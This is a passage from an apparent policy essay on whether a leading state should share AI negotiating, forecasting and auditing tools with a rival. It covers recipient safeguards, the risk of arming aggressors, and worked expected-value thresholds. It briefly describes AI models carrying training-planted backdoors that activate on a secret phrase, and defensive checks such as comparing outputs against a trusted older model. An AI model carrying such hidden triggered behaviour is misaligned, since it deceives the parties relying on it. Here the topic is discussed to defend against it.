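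This history also hurts honest leaders. A follower that thinks a tool may well be rigged should refuse it even if it is free. Suppose a sound tool raises the follower's share from 37.5 to 45, and a rigged one lowers it to 30. The gain and the loss are both 7.5, so the follower should accept only if it thinks the tool is more likely to be sound than rigged. If a rigged tool could also expose its military secrets, for a total loss of 60, the follower would have to be about 89% sure that the tool is sound.

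### What a recipient should ask for

A follower would first need to inspect the actual system it will use, not just a description of it. For an AI model, reading the code isn't enough, because training could have planted behaviour that appears only in response to a secret phrase. The follower could run the same negotiations through an older, simpler model that it trusts and investigate wherever the two disagree. It would also need to check the hardware, since a compromised computer can leak the instructions given to even a sound model.

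The government would also need its own copy of the tool, to keep its instructions private and to still have the tool if talks collapse. A copy is of little use without the chips to run it, so a government that imported all its chips might also need a stockpile or a second supplier.

Lastly, the follower must be able to adapt the tool and repair any flaws it finds. Its laws, language and aims will differ from the leader's, and a model trained mostly on the leader's examples may reflect the leader's idea of a fair compromise. If the follower couldn't make repairs itself, it would depend on updates from the country it was negotiating with, and any update could reintroduce a problem that the inspection had ruled out.

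These requirements are easy to reconcile for a delegate, because the follower can change its own negotiator as it likes. They conflict for an auditor, because an inspection would be worthless if one side could alter the auditor after the other had inspected it. Each side should therefore keep a copy for testing, but changes to the version they use should need the consent of both.

Open release meets all of these requirements for a country with enough chips and engineers, while sale over the internet meets almost none. A gift may meet them if it includes the model itself. Joint development also gives the recipient people who know how the tool was built. That knowledge may matter most for an AI model, because it is hard to understand from a finished copy.

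### Does sharing arm an aggressor?

The strongest case against sharing is that the recipient may be planning an attack. It could use a forecasting system to predict when its victim would be weakest, and a good AI negotiator to keep the victim's allies from helping. Even a confidential auditor could help two aggressors check that neither was about to betray the other. The leader also can't take back a copy after sharing it.

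The leader has to weigh the danger against what it gains if the recipient is peaceful. If sharing an auditor would gain the leader 7.5 units with a peaceful recipient and lose it 30 with an aggressor, sharing is worthwhile when the leader thinks the chance of an aggressor is below 20%.

But a determined aggressor would probably get a similar tool before long. If it would have built its own within four months, and the 30 units are the harm it could do in a year, sharing early adds only about 10 units of harm. The threshold then rises to 43%. The benefit doesn't shrink in the same way, because the leader has no reason to trust an auditor that the follower builds alone. This argument is weaker for a negotiating system, because the follower's own version would bring most of the same benefits a few months later, so the leader gives up less by waiting.

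The underlying model is the most dangerous thing to share. A government that receives a frontier model to run an auditor can also use it for cyberattacks. The leader could reduce that risk by building the auditor on an older model that its rival can already match. This auditor would be less capable, but it would give the rival no new weapon and would be easier for the rival to inspect.

The two sides could also run a shared auditor in a neutral country, on machines that need a key from each side to start. The follower would not have its own copy of the system, but the leader couldn't cut off the follower's access and keep using the system alone. An aggressor would have to seize the building to take the system and adapt it for other purposes.
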